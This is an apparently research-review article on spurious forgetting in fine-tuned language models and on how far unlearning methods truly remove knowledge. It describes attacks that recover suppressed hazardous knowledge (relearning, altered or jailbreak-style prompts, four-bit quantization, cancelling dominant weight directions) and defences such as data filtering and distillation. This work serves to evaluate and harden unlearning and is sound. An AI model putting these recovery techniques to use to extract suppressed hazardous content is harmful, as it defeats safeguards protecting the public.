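Fine-tuning a language model on new facts often causes an unintended, sharp drop in its recall of old ones, as if the new facts had overwritten them. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where performance falls but the knowledge remains.

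Zheng and colleagues trained a model on the invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they retrained the model on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Even at the end of fine-tuning, the same retraining brought accuracy on the untrained half to 96%. They concluded that the model had lost its "task alignment", its ability to apply what it had stored to this kind of question.

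That explanation leaves open what changes inside the network. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), proposes a mechanism based on an associative memory. It also describes a more surprising case, in which old facts return even though the model trains only on the new facts that displaced them.

### Recall that collapses and recovers

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B. Each set had 2,000 people with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. For each attribute, the researchers randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the people in A and the other for the people in B. Once the model could recall every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

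In the transformer with only attention layers, recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then slowly declined to 29% after 1,200 steps. In a version that also had feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53%, returned to 93%, and then declined to 75%. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the people in A, so the recovery must have come from information still in the model's weights. Recall of B barely changed while recall of A collapsed.

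Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts in A. It still linked most people to the right city, for example, but gave some city from B's half a higher score.

### How new facts move old ones together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a small key-value memory in which all keys have something in common. The key for fact *i* is

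*k*ᵢ = √α *μ* + √(1 − α) *e*ᵢ

where *μ* is a unit vector shared by every key and *e*ᵢ is a random unit vector specific to that fact. Here α measures the shared part of the keys, not the load. The random parts barely overlap, so any two keys have an overlap of about α. In the transformer, the shared part comes from wording, because every question about a hometown uses similar phrases.

One weight matrix turns each key into a hidden state *h*ᵢ. A normalisation layer rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into a score for each possible answer. The simulations used α = 0.5, 32 possible answers, and 128 facts in each of A, B and the new set.

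Training on a new fact *j* changes the first matrix along that fact's key, which moves the hidden state of every old fact whose key overlaps with it:

rate of change of *h*ᵢ = −(1/*n*) Σ (*k*ⱼ·*k*ᵢ) δⱼ ≈ −α δ̄

The sum runs over the *n* new facts, δⱼ is the gradient of fact *j*'s loss with respect to its hidden state, and δ̄ is the average of these gradients. Since every overlap is about α, all the old hidden states move in nearly the same direction at nearly the same speed. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

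The average gradient is large at first because the model spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves, while the new answers all lie in B's half. Every new fact therefore pushes the predictions towards B's half. The rest of each push depends on the particular answer, and these parts mostly cancel in the average.

For example, suppose the right answer for an old fact scores 5, the next best answer in A's half scores 3, and the best answer in B's half scores 2. If the common shift adds 4 to every score in B's half, the model will choose the answer from B's half that now scores 6. But the right answer still leads its own half by 2 points, and reversing the shift would make it the model's choice again.

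The shift also builds up much faster than the model learns individual facts. The average gradient moves every hidden state with weight α (0.5 in the simulations), whereas a new fact's own gradient moves its hidden state with weight 1/*n* (about 0.008). Old facts therefore become inaccessible before the model has learned many new ones.

### Why normalisation reverses the shift

A normalised hidden state has a fixed length, so a larger common shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. If the specific part has length 1 and the shift adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it, normalisation reduces the specific part to 1/√5, about 45% of its former length.

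Early in fine-tuning, this shift reduces the error on the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their specific parts point to the right answers and the shift increases the error. Further training therefore shrinks the shift, which also reduces the error on the old facts because they share it.

Palit and colleagues derive an equation for the size of the shift, *s*:

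rate of change of *s* = α√*d* · σ(σγ_sh − *s*γ_ind) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here *d* is the dimension of the hidden state and σ is the length of the specific part. The shared margin, γ_sh, measures how much a push along the shared direction favours the right answers for the new facts over the model's current predictions. The individual margin, γ_ind, measures the same for the specific parts.

The shared margin is positive at first but soon falls to nearly zero, because the shift can move predictions into the right half but cannot move them to a particular answer within it. The individual margin starts negative, which makes the shift grow. When the individual margin turns positive, the shift begins to shrink towards a small value, σγ_sh/γ_ind.

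Recovery is incomplete partly because both margins approach zero as the model learns the new facts, so the shift can stop shrinking before it disappears. The second matrix also keeps some of its bias towards B's half. Freezing that matrix raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

A fuller version of the equation reproduced the shift in the simulations to within 1% of its range. This match supports the explanation of what drives the shift, but does not show that the equation can forecast it, because the researchers took the margins from the network at each step.

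### Why the slower loss continues

The specific parts of the keys also overlap slightly by chance. In the 128-dimensional simulations, two random unit vectors typically have an overlap of about 0.09, positive or negative. Each new fact therefore also moves each old one in its own way. If εᵢ is how far old fact *i* has moved relative to the average old fact, then

rate of change of εᵢ = −(√(1 − α)/*n*) Σ [*k*ⱼ·(*e*ᵢ − ē)] δⱼ

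where ē is the average of the old facts' specific parts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on εᵢ, so no force pulls the fact back to its old position. These individual movements accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors, and they cause the slow decline, which Palit and colleagues call erosion. When the network got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact.

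When the researchers blocked all changes along *μ* during fine-tuning, recall of A no longer collapsed, but it still eroded. After 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the others' lowest recall during fine-tuning from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. As in the early relearning experiments, practising some facts helped the others mainly by reversing a change they shared.

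The full pattern requires all three ingredients, as Palit and colleagues showed by changing them one at a time.

| Change to the small memory | Effect on recall of A |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse, partial recovery, slow erosion |
| Smaller shared part in the keys | Slower collapse, then only gradual loss as α approaches 0 |
| New answers from both halves | Gradual loss only |
| No normalisation, or a standard ReLU layer instead | Collapse without recovery |

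When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states moved together almost as far, but the movement pushed scores towards B's half only a tenth as strongly, so it hid few facts. A large common movement is therefore harmless unless it favours competing answers.

### Removing the shift from trained transformers

To test the explanation in the synthetic transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated how much fine-tuning had changed the answer scores for each attribute, on average, across everyone in A. Subtracting this average change from each person's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, the subtraction raised accuracy at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. Because the correction was the same for everyone, it could not have supplied information about which answer belonged to whom.

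Individual movements still contributed to the collapse. When the researchers applied only the average change, recall fell less than in the real model. The common shift brought many old facts close to losing to an answer in B's half, and individual movements then made them lose.

The timing also fitted the theory. With different learning rates and batch sizes, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. This percentage depends on the number of new facts, though, and was 89% with only 125 new people. A higher learning rate also made the collapse deeper, which the theory does not explain.

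Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 real-world facts. It recalled 87% of them at the start. In one run, the new facts gave invented people random employers, birth cities, nationalities and languages. In another, the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. At several points, the researchers compared each weight matrix with its original version and removed the strongest direction of change.

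| New facts | Fine-tuning step | Old facts recalled | With strongest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Removing the strongest direction also reduced recall of the new facts, so it might have just returned the model to an earlier stage of training. But when the two models were compared at equal recall of new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one. In the product run, for instance, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%.

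Without any edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered in the run with invented people but kept falling in the run with products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes the shift. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways. They also studied only one pretrained model and expect recovery to be weaker on real data than in their small memory, which they deliberately made extreme.

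The edit requires the original weights, which already contain the old facts. It can therefore show how fine-tuning hid the facts, but it cannot recover them from the fine-tuned weights alone.

### Which facts new learning damages

A common shift affects many old facts at once. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied why fine-tuning damages some facts more than others. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. As the model learned the new answers, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from 93% to 78%. When they left out the unfamiliar questions, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

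Their explanation treats the model as a linear memory, in which each new fact adds crosstalk to an old one in proportion to their key overlap, ρ. The crosstalk from many new facts adds up like random noise, and the model forgets the old fact if a wrong answer overtakes the right one. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the probability as

*P*(forget) ≈ *g*(*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*)))

where *g* is a decreasing function, *m* is the lead that the right answer had before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, *d* is the dimension of the keys, and *S* is the sum of ρ² over all the new facts. Doubling the learning rate therefore does as much harm as quadrupling the number of new facts with the same overlaps. Doubling the lead or quadrupling the dimension would offset either change.

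To test the role of overlap, they taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two further sets used the realistic names with one or two pieces replaced by random ones. The table shows how similar the model's internal representations of each set were to those of real cities before fine-tuning, and how far accuracy on known facts then fell.

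| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented places, realistic names reduced accuracy by 39 points, but identifiers reduced it by only about 4. This is strong evidence that the number of new facts matters much less when their keys differ from the old ones. The size of the lead seems to matter too. In the earlier experiment, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had answered correctly only under some prompts, compared with 13 on facts it had answered reliably. Kaplan and colleagues did not test the effect of dimension separately.

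However, the formula ranks the conditions incorrectly if the similarities in the table are used as ρ. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names cannot give more than 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage than the names, but they did less than half as much. One possible reason is that much of the 0.45 comes from something all the model's representations share, which would move old facts together instead of scattering them. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, not to how much they cause. Their derivation assumes, for example, that no two new facts have the same answer, but many of the invented places shared a country.

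The damage Kaplan and colleagues observed looks more like erosion than a common shift, because the model's representations of known places moved relative to one another. The training data also included familiar facts, which would have limited a common shift in the associative memory that Palit and colleagues studied. But Kaplan and colleagues did not try to recover the damaged facts, and they note that some may have become harder to recall without being lost.

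### What this implies for unlearning

Neither Palit and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues studied deliberate unlearning, so applying their results to it requires some inference. Moving many facts in the same direction would be a form of shared suppression, because the differences between them can survive and further training can reverse the movement. RMU's single target vector may have this effect. A method must alter the facts individually to destroy them.

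Individual changes may still not remove a fact, because they can interfere with its recall without erasing it, as in an overloaded Hopfield network. Palit and colleagues found that eroded facts did not recover during further fine-tuning, but did not test whether relearning could restore them.

Experiments on unlearning suggest that changes along widely shared directions are easier to undo. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined the 50 directions in which a model's activity on the forget set varied most. These carried general content, such as the word "virus" and common English words. Among all the directions analysed, these 50 accounted for 33% to 41% of the changes made by existing unlearning methods and 34% of those made by a relearning attack, but only about 6% of those made by the paper's own method. After relearning, the paper's method had reduced the probability of the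 forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best existing method.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain this with a linear approximation. They calculate that *T* steps of relearning reverse a share 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*) of the change in a direction, where σ² is now the variance of the model's activity in that direction and *c* is a constant. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed about 21% in a direction with a tenth of the variance.

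They tested this on cybersecurity questions, retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and measuring its accuracy on others. The original Llama 3.1 8B model scored 57.6%. A standard unlearning method cut this to 27.3%, but retraining raised it to 55.8%. When they added two techniques that avoid the dominant directions, unlearning cut the score to 25.9% and retraining raised it only to 31.6%, with little loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique that filters the gradients. When they used only their own technique, retraining still raised the score to 52.0%.

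These results are consistent with the distinction between shared and individual changes but do not establish it. A direction specific to hazardous biology may be common to thousands of biological facts, so a method that uses it could move those facts together. Slower relearning does not prove removal either, because under the same formula a longer attack would reverse more of the change.

Cheng and Amiri found a possible parallel to collapse and erosion when they moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their unlearned ones. The model stopped reproducing the wording of the forgotten text before other measures showed deeper forgetting. They describe this as suppression followed by unlearning, but they did not separate shared movements from individual ones.

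A large shift in a model's average activity can accompany permanent damage. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 successive deletion requests. At a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning restored it to 80.0%. At six times that rate, forget-set accuracy fell to zero and relearning raised it only to 2.1%, but accuracy on the retain set also stayed near zero. The average activity in each layer moved more than ten times as far as at the lower rate. The higher rate probably also changed how the facts were represented relative to one another, which an average cannot reveal. A developer could check by subtracting the average movement from each fact's representation and measuring the movement that remains.

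## Reaching a suppressed fact without retraining

An unlearned model may produce a suppressed fact without retraining if someone asks for it differently or changes the model's weights in a way that carries no information about the fact.

Associative memory theory predicts that, with fixed weights, many cues lead to each stored item, so a method that blocks some of them may leave others working. Suppose an engineer subtracts half of pattern A's term from the eight-unit network, which leaves A stable. The cue with unit 1 flipped always led back to A before, but now it does so only if unit 1 updates before units 3, 6 and 8, which happens one time in four. Otherwise the network ends in the mirror image of B, so a tester who tried only this cue would usually conclude that A was gone.

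Dehghani notes that the measured size of a basin depends partly on how the tester draws the cues. One successful cue proves that the item can be recalled, but a failed cue doesn't prove that it can't, because other cues may still work. The linear memory has no settling process, but it behaves similarly. Silencing one of three phrasings leaves the other two able to recall the answer.

### Eight methods under altered prompts

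In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They asked the models the WMDP biology questions as written and in altered forms, such as translations, rephrasings and versions with irrelevant text added.

The original Zephyr 7B answered 66.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A method called Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) reduced this to about 30%, but adding one kind of text unrelated to biology raised it to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The added text didn't contain the answers, so they must have come from the weights.

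Altered prompts recovered little suppressed knowledge from models treated with the other seven methods. RMU resisted these prompts and kept most of the model's general ability. TAR, designed to resist later tampering, also resisted them, but general accuracy fell, so broader damage may explain some of its resistance.

A model can also score badly because it doesn't reply in the expected form. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four option letters, and about 40% of those were right. So Jang and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model gave to the four letters, regardless of what it wrote. This gave similar scores across the methods. They then trained small classifiers to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. This worked for ELM when the prompt included the irrelevant text, but not for RMU.

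In the relearning experiments, brief retraining brings back most of what RMU suppresses, even when the model could not have learned the answers from the training text. This contradicts Jang and colleagues' description of RMU as robust removal. Knowledge can therefore remain in the weights even when altered prompts fail to elicit it and a classifier finds no sign of it in the model's activity.

### Well-connected facts and the wording of questions

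In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked whether facts with many connections to other facts are more likely to leak after unlearning. They built two maps of linked entities, one from the Harry Potter novels and one from Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored each question by the entities it named:

score = Σ (number of mentions) × 0.85^*h*

Here *h* is the number of links between an entity and the nearest of a few central entities. A question scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 if it names a central character and another character two links away, each once.

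The researchers tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. The first, WHP, trains the model to continue the unwanted text with generic wording. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. They also rewrote some questions to name more or fewer entities while asking for the same fact.

| Model | Correlation of score with recall | Recall after raising low scores | Recall after lowering high scores |
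|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | not tested | not tested |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | 11% → 69% | 74% → 12% |
| After gradient ascent | −0.14 to −0.25 | 13% → 4% | 37% → 62% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP suppresses the answers but leaves the connections behind them intact, while gradient ascent disrupts those connections and comes closer to erasure. The last figure in the table is evidence against their conclusion about gradient ascent. Naming fewer entities raised recall after gradient ascent from 37% to 62% with the weights unchanged, so the model still stored many of the facts it had failed to recall. More likely, the names themselves triggered the suppression. Gradient ascent had trained the model on text full of those names, and in a linear memory, suppressing the response to one key most weakens recall from the cues that overlap most with it.

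The rise from 11% to 69% after WHP is harder to interpret, because a question that names more characters may contain more clues to its answer. Measuring how much those clues help would require testing a model that was never trained on the novels.

Recall also changed when a question appeared to come from someone in authority. After gradient ascent, it rose by 5 to 17 percentage points in every model and on both subjects. After WHP, the change ranged from −5 to +18 points. The gradient ascent result is hard to reconcile with the correlations, because authority framing also gave questions the highest scores, which should have lowered recall. Framing evidently affects recall in a way that the score does not capture.

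### Repeated answers to one question

A model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most unlearning tests always take the most likely word, and so miss answers that appear only in some draws. A suppressed answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes repeated sampling among its recovery tests.

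Repeated sampling needs a comparison with a model that never learned the fact, because random guessing among four options would produce the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation can undo an edit that is smaller than the rounding step. With *N* bits, a simple method replaces each weight *w* with

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*|/2^(*N*−1)

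where Δ is the rounding step and the maximum is taken over a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, the step is 0.1 with four bits and 0.00625 with eight. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Four-bit rounding turns both values into 0.3 and so undoes the edit. Eight-bit rounding turns them into about 0.319 and 0.331, so the edit survives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can reverse unlearning. They reported that methods that also protected the retain set left 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and that rounding to four bits raised this to 83%. In one test, models had to continue passages from the Harry Potter novels, and an exact reproduction would score 100.

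| Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The NPO result is strong evidence of suppression, because rounding adds no information about the novels and the retrained model stayed at 13.6. Gradient ascent with retain-set training ended only slightly above the retrained model's score. Gradient ascent alone also destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained material, so its scores of zero are weak evidence of removal.

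The evidence is weaker for questions about the novels' content. The rounded NPO model scored 31.9 on these, but the rounded retrained model scored 24.1, probably because the retain set contained fan-written pages about the same books. The 83% average therefore probably overstates how much knowledge rounding recovered.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain why unlearning makes such small changes. If a developer lets the loss on the retain set rise by at most ε and spreads the edit evenly over *n* weights, each weight can move by at most about

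√(2ε/(*nF*))

where *F* measures how sensitive that loss is to a typical weight. With eight billion weights, ε = 0.02 and *F* = 1, the limit is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest four-bit step in the model they studied was 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 380 times larger.

Part of such an edit survives rounding. The edit pushes at most about one weight in 380 across a rounding boundary, and each of those weights moves by a whole step. Rounding thus turns a small, coordinated change into large jumps in a few scattered weights, which may no longer suppress the answer.

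In their own tests on hazardous biology, Sadhu and colleagues found that rounding raised accuracy by at most about seven percentage points, a much smaller effect than it had on the wording of novels. Rounding often failed to undo preference-style methods, but mainly because those methods had little effect to undo: together with a related group, they had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average.

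Sadhu and colleagues propose confining the edit to selected layers and enlarging each change until it exceeds the rounding step. With this method, rounding lowered accuracy on the unwanted questions by another four points. Enlarging the changes ensures that the rounded weights differ from the original model's, but not that the knowledge is gone.

Other recent methods also resist rounding, though not always fully. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten content at eight or four bits, but some loss of general ability at four. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit rounding did not bring back forgotten books, but it raised the score on questions about forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) seeks a weight-space basin in which the unlearning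 holds. Such a basin protects against rounding, but it does not show that the weights hold no trace of the content.

### Edits that lie in almost one direction

The editing method ROME adds a single term to one weight matrix, of the same form as a write *vk*ᵀ in the linear memory. Any matrix can be written as a sum of such terms,

*W* = Σ σᵢ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢᵀ

where σᵢ is the size of each term, the vectors *a*ᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the vectors *b*ᵢ. If an edit is much larger than anything already in the matrix, it nearly coincides with the largest term. Someone could then remove it without knowing which fact it changed.

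In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this as a defence against malicious edits. Without using the original weights, they removed the largest terms from matrices that ROME had edited, then counted how often the model's next word matched the original model's.

| Model | Original answer restored, one term removed | Best result, up to 15 terms removed |
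|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% |

The largest term closely matched the edit in GPT-2 XL (cosine similarity 0.98) but not in Llama 3 (0.20). The original answers may have come from the rest of the edited matrix or from other layers. In either case, the edits had suppressed the answers without removing them. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) cautions that one term may carry information about several facts, so removing the whole term can affect more than the intended edit.

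Some unlearning methods make similarly concentrated changes. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) introduced LUNAR, which redirects a model's internal activity on forget-set questions so that it says it cannot answer. In an informal test posted on an online forum, LUNAR's change to a Llama 2 model was almost a single term. Cancelling that term's direction restored all the forgotten facts about invented contracts. Cancelling an estimate of the direction, made without the original weights, restored 45% of them.

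A developer could make this kind of reversal harder by spreading the change over many directions and avoiding the dominant ones, as Xiao and colleagues did to resist relearning.

### A model that no prompt could recover

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* describes a case where prompts and rounding both failed completely. The forget set in its gradient ascent experiments on Yi-6B consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. At a learning rate between the two described earlier, accuracy on this set fell from 78.9% to 0.00%.

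Four-bit rounding left accuracy at 0.00%. Rephrased inputs, examples from the forget set, and a prompt written to bypass a model's safeguards raised it to 0.03% at most, while relearning on the forget set raised it to 78.2%. The model's average internal activity followed the same pattern. Its distance from the original, on the study's measure, was 31.7 after unlearning, 32.2 after rounding, and 1.0 after relearning.

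The researchers classify this extreme case as a collapse on both forgotten and retained material. An overloaded Hopfield network is in a similar condition.

Relearning used the forgotten passages themselves, and the study had no reference model retrained without them, so the return to 78.2% accuracy does not by itself prove that the model still held those passages. Relearning with the same amount of retained text raised accuracy to 75.9%, and unrelated text raised it to 65.7%. The original model scored 65.5% on retained material, so much of the recovery may have come from a general ability to predict text.

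The ability to predict abstracts and code must still have been in the weights when every prompt failed, since so little training could not have taught a blank network to do it this well. The failure of every prompt is therefore not evidence that the ability was removed. The experiment does not show how often prompts would fail after a more selective method that kept the rest of the model working.

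### Which findings need basins

None of these recoveries requires a transformer to settle into a stored state. Overlapping keys are enough to explain why another wording can recall a suppressed answer, and why names in a question can strengthen or weaken the suppression. A concentrated edit is reversible because it is one large term in a sum. The effect of rounding depends on the size of the edit relative to the rounding step. Repeated sampling has an effect that depends on how much probability the answer still has.

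Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, describe attention as matching a cue to keys, so recall can fail when the cue does not match the right key, even if the content is present. To test this, they took pairs of similar prompts and replaced the values computed from one with those from the other. The models tended to answer as if given the prompt that supplied the values. These keys and values come from words in the prompt, however, so the experiment does not show how a model recalls facts stored in its weights.

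Text generation comes closest to settling into a basin of attraction when a model writes several words in a row, because each word becomes part of the next input. In an example from *Leak@k*, once the model had sampled the first digit of a suppressed number, it assigned much higher probability to the remaining digits. This resembles completing a pattern from a fragment. But a Hopfield network also corrects errors in its cue, whereas a transformer generating text in the ordinary way cannot change the words it has already written.

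A sudden return of the right answer is not evidence of a basin of attraction. In the linear memory, the strength of an answer varies smoothly with key overlap, but a model that picks the highest-scoring answer can still switch from wrong to right after a very small change in the cue.

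## Models trained so that the knowledge is absent or separable

All the methods so far start from a network in which the unwanted content is already spread across weights that are also used for other things. Developers can avoid this by keeping the content out of the training data or confining it to weights that are easy to delete. If the network is already trained, they can use its outputs to train a new one.

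### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged the main training documents that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strong version of the filter discarded every flagged document. The weak version did the same except in the last phase of training, when a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Filtering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

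O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the missing subject to try to teach it to them. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more. They expect collecting good training text to be the harder part.

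Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text tests for hidden knowledge more directly, because the text teaches little about the subject. This training left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity.

A model trained on filtered data is already the retrained reference for the documents that the filter removed, because it never trained on them. It may still have the knowledge if the filter missed relevant documents or if the model can infer the knowledge from the remaining data. Filtering cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, and a developer could not retrain a large model for every privacy request.

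Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models answered well. Any retrained reference model able to use such information would do the same, so this result does not count as a failure of removal, but it matters for safety if a model can search the web. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this use of the prompt, but neither that combination nor any other defence they tested withstood the abstracts and fine-tuning together.

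### Filtering words instead of documents

Unwanted content often appears in documents that are mostly about something else. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It either hides the medical tokens from the model or lets the model read them without learning to predict them.

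Hiding the medical parts of documents during training had a much larger effect than removing whole documents. A 1.8-billion-weight model trained with those parts hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both effects grew with model size.

The advantage in relearning was smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, but the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The result for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported, although the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of success.

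*DETER* (2026) filters medical documents out of the training data, then uses some of them during pretraining for updates that suppress what the model would otherwise learn about medicine. In models of up to one billion weights, this made medical knowledge substantially harder to acquire by fine-tuning than filtering alone did. But the finished weights depend on the documents used in those updates, so by the definition of removal, the model is further from the retrained reference than a model trained with filtering alone.

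### Slow relearning without removal, and removal without slow relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that resistance to relearning and absence of information can each occur without the other.

One example is a network with a single weight, which starts at 0 and is also the network's output. The network learns one secret label, either +1 or −1, and then a series of harmless examples whose label is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the secret label moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and each harmless example shrinks it by a tenth. After 20 harmless examples, the weight's magnitude is about 0.012, and its sign still reveals the secret label. But relearning the label to within 0.1 takes 22 steps, the same number as for a weight never trained on it, so a test of savings, which checks for faster relearning,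 would not detect anything.

They also construct a network that holds no information about the unwanted labels and still learns them in one step. Learning speed depends on a network's gradients, which can still make an answer easy to learn after the network has lost information about it.

The same problem affects the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues rewrote a model's weights in a way that kept its outputs the same but changed how quickly fine-tuning worked. They then trained the models on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps, three times each.

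| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with rewritten weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for the form of the weights. They tested a much shorter attack than the original 10,000 steps, and accuracy on the training questions mostly measures new learning. On the other questions, the filtered model remained six points behind, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. The result means that relearning speed is evidence about memory only when the models compared learn equally easily in other respects. It does not suggest that the removed documents left anything in the filtered model.

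### Training a new network on an unlearned model's outputs

Distillation into fresh weights does not require labelling a whole training corpus. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first asked whether training a model to behave exactly like one retrained without the unwanted knowledge is enough to remove that knowledge. They trained one model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until their outputs agreed almost perfectly.

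The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model when both were retrained on it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The starting weights explain the difference. Suppose an early layer of a network still recalls an unwanted answer and a later layer blocks it. A copy of that network already matches its outputs, so the error is zero and training does not change the early layer. A student that starts with random weights must also learn to give no answer, but it can do so without storing the answer, and the first network's outputs do not reveal what the answer was.

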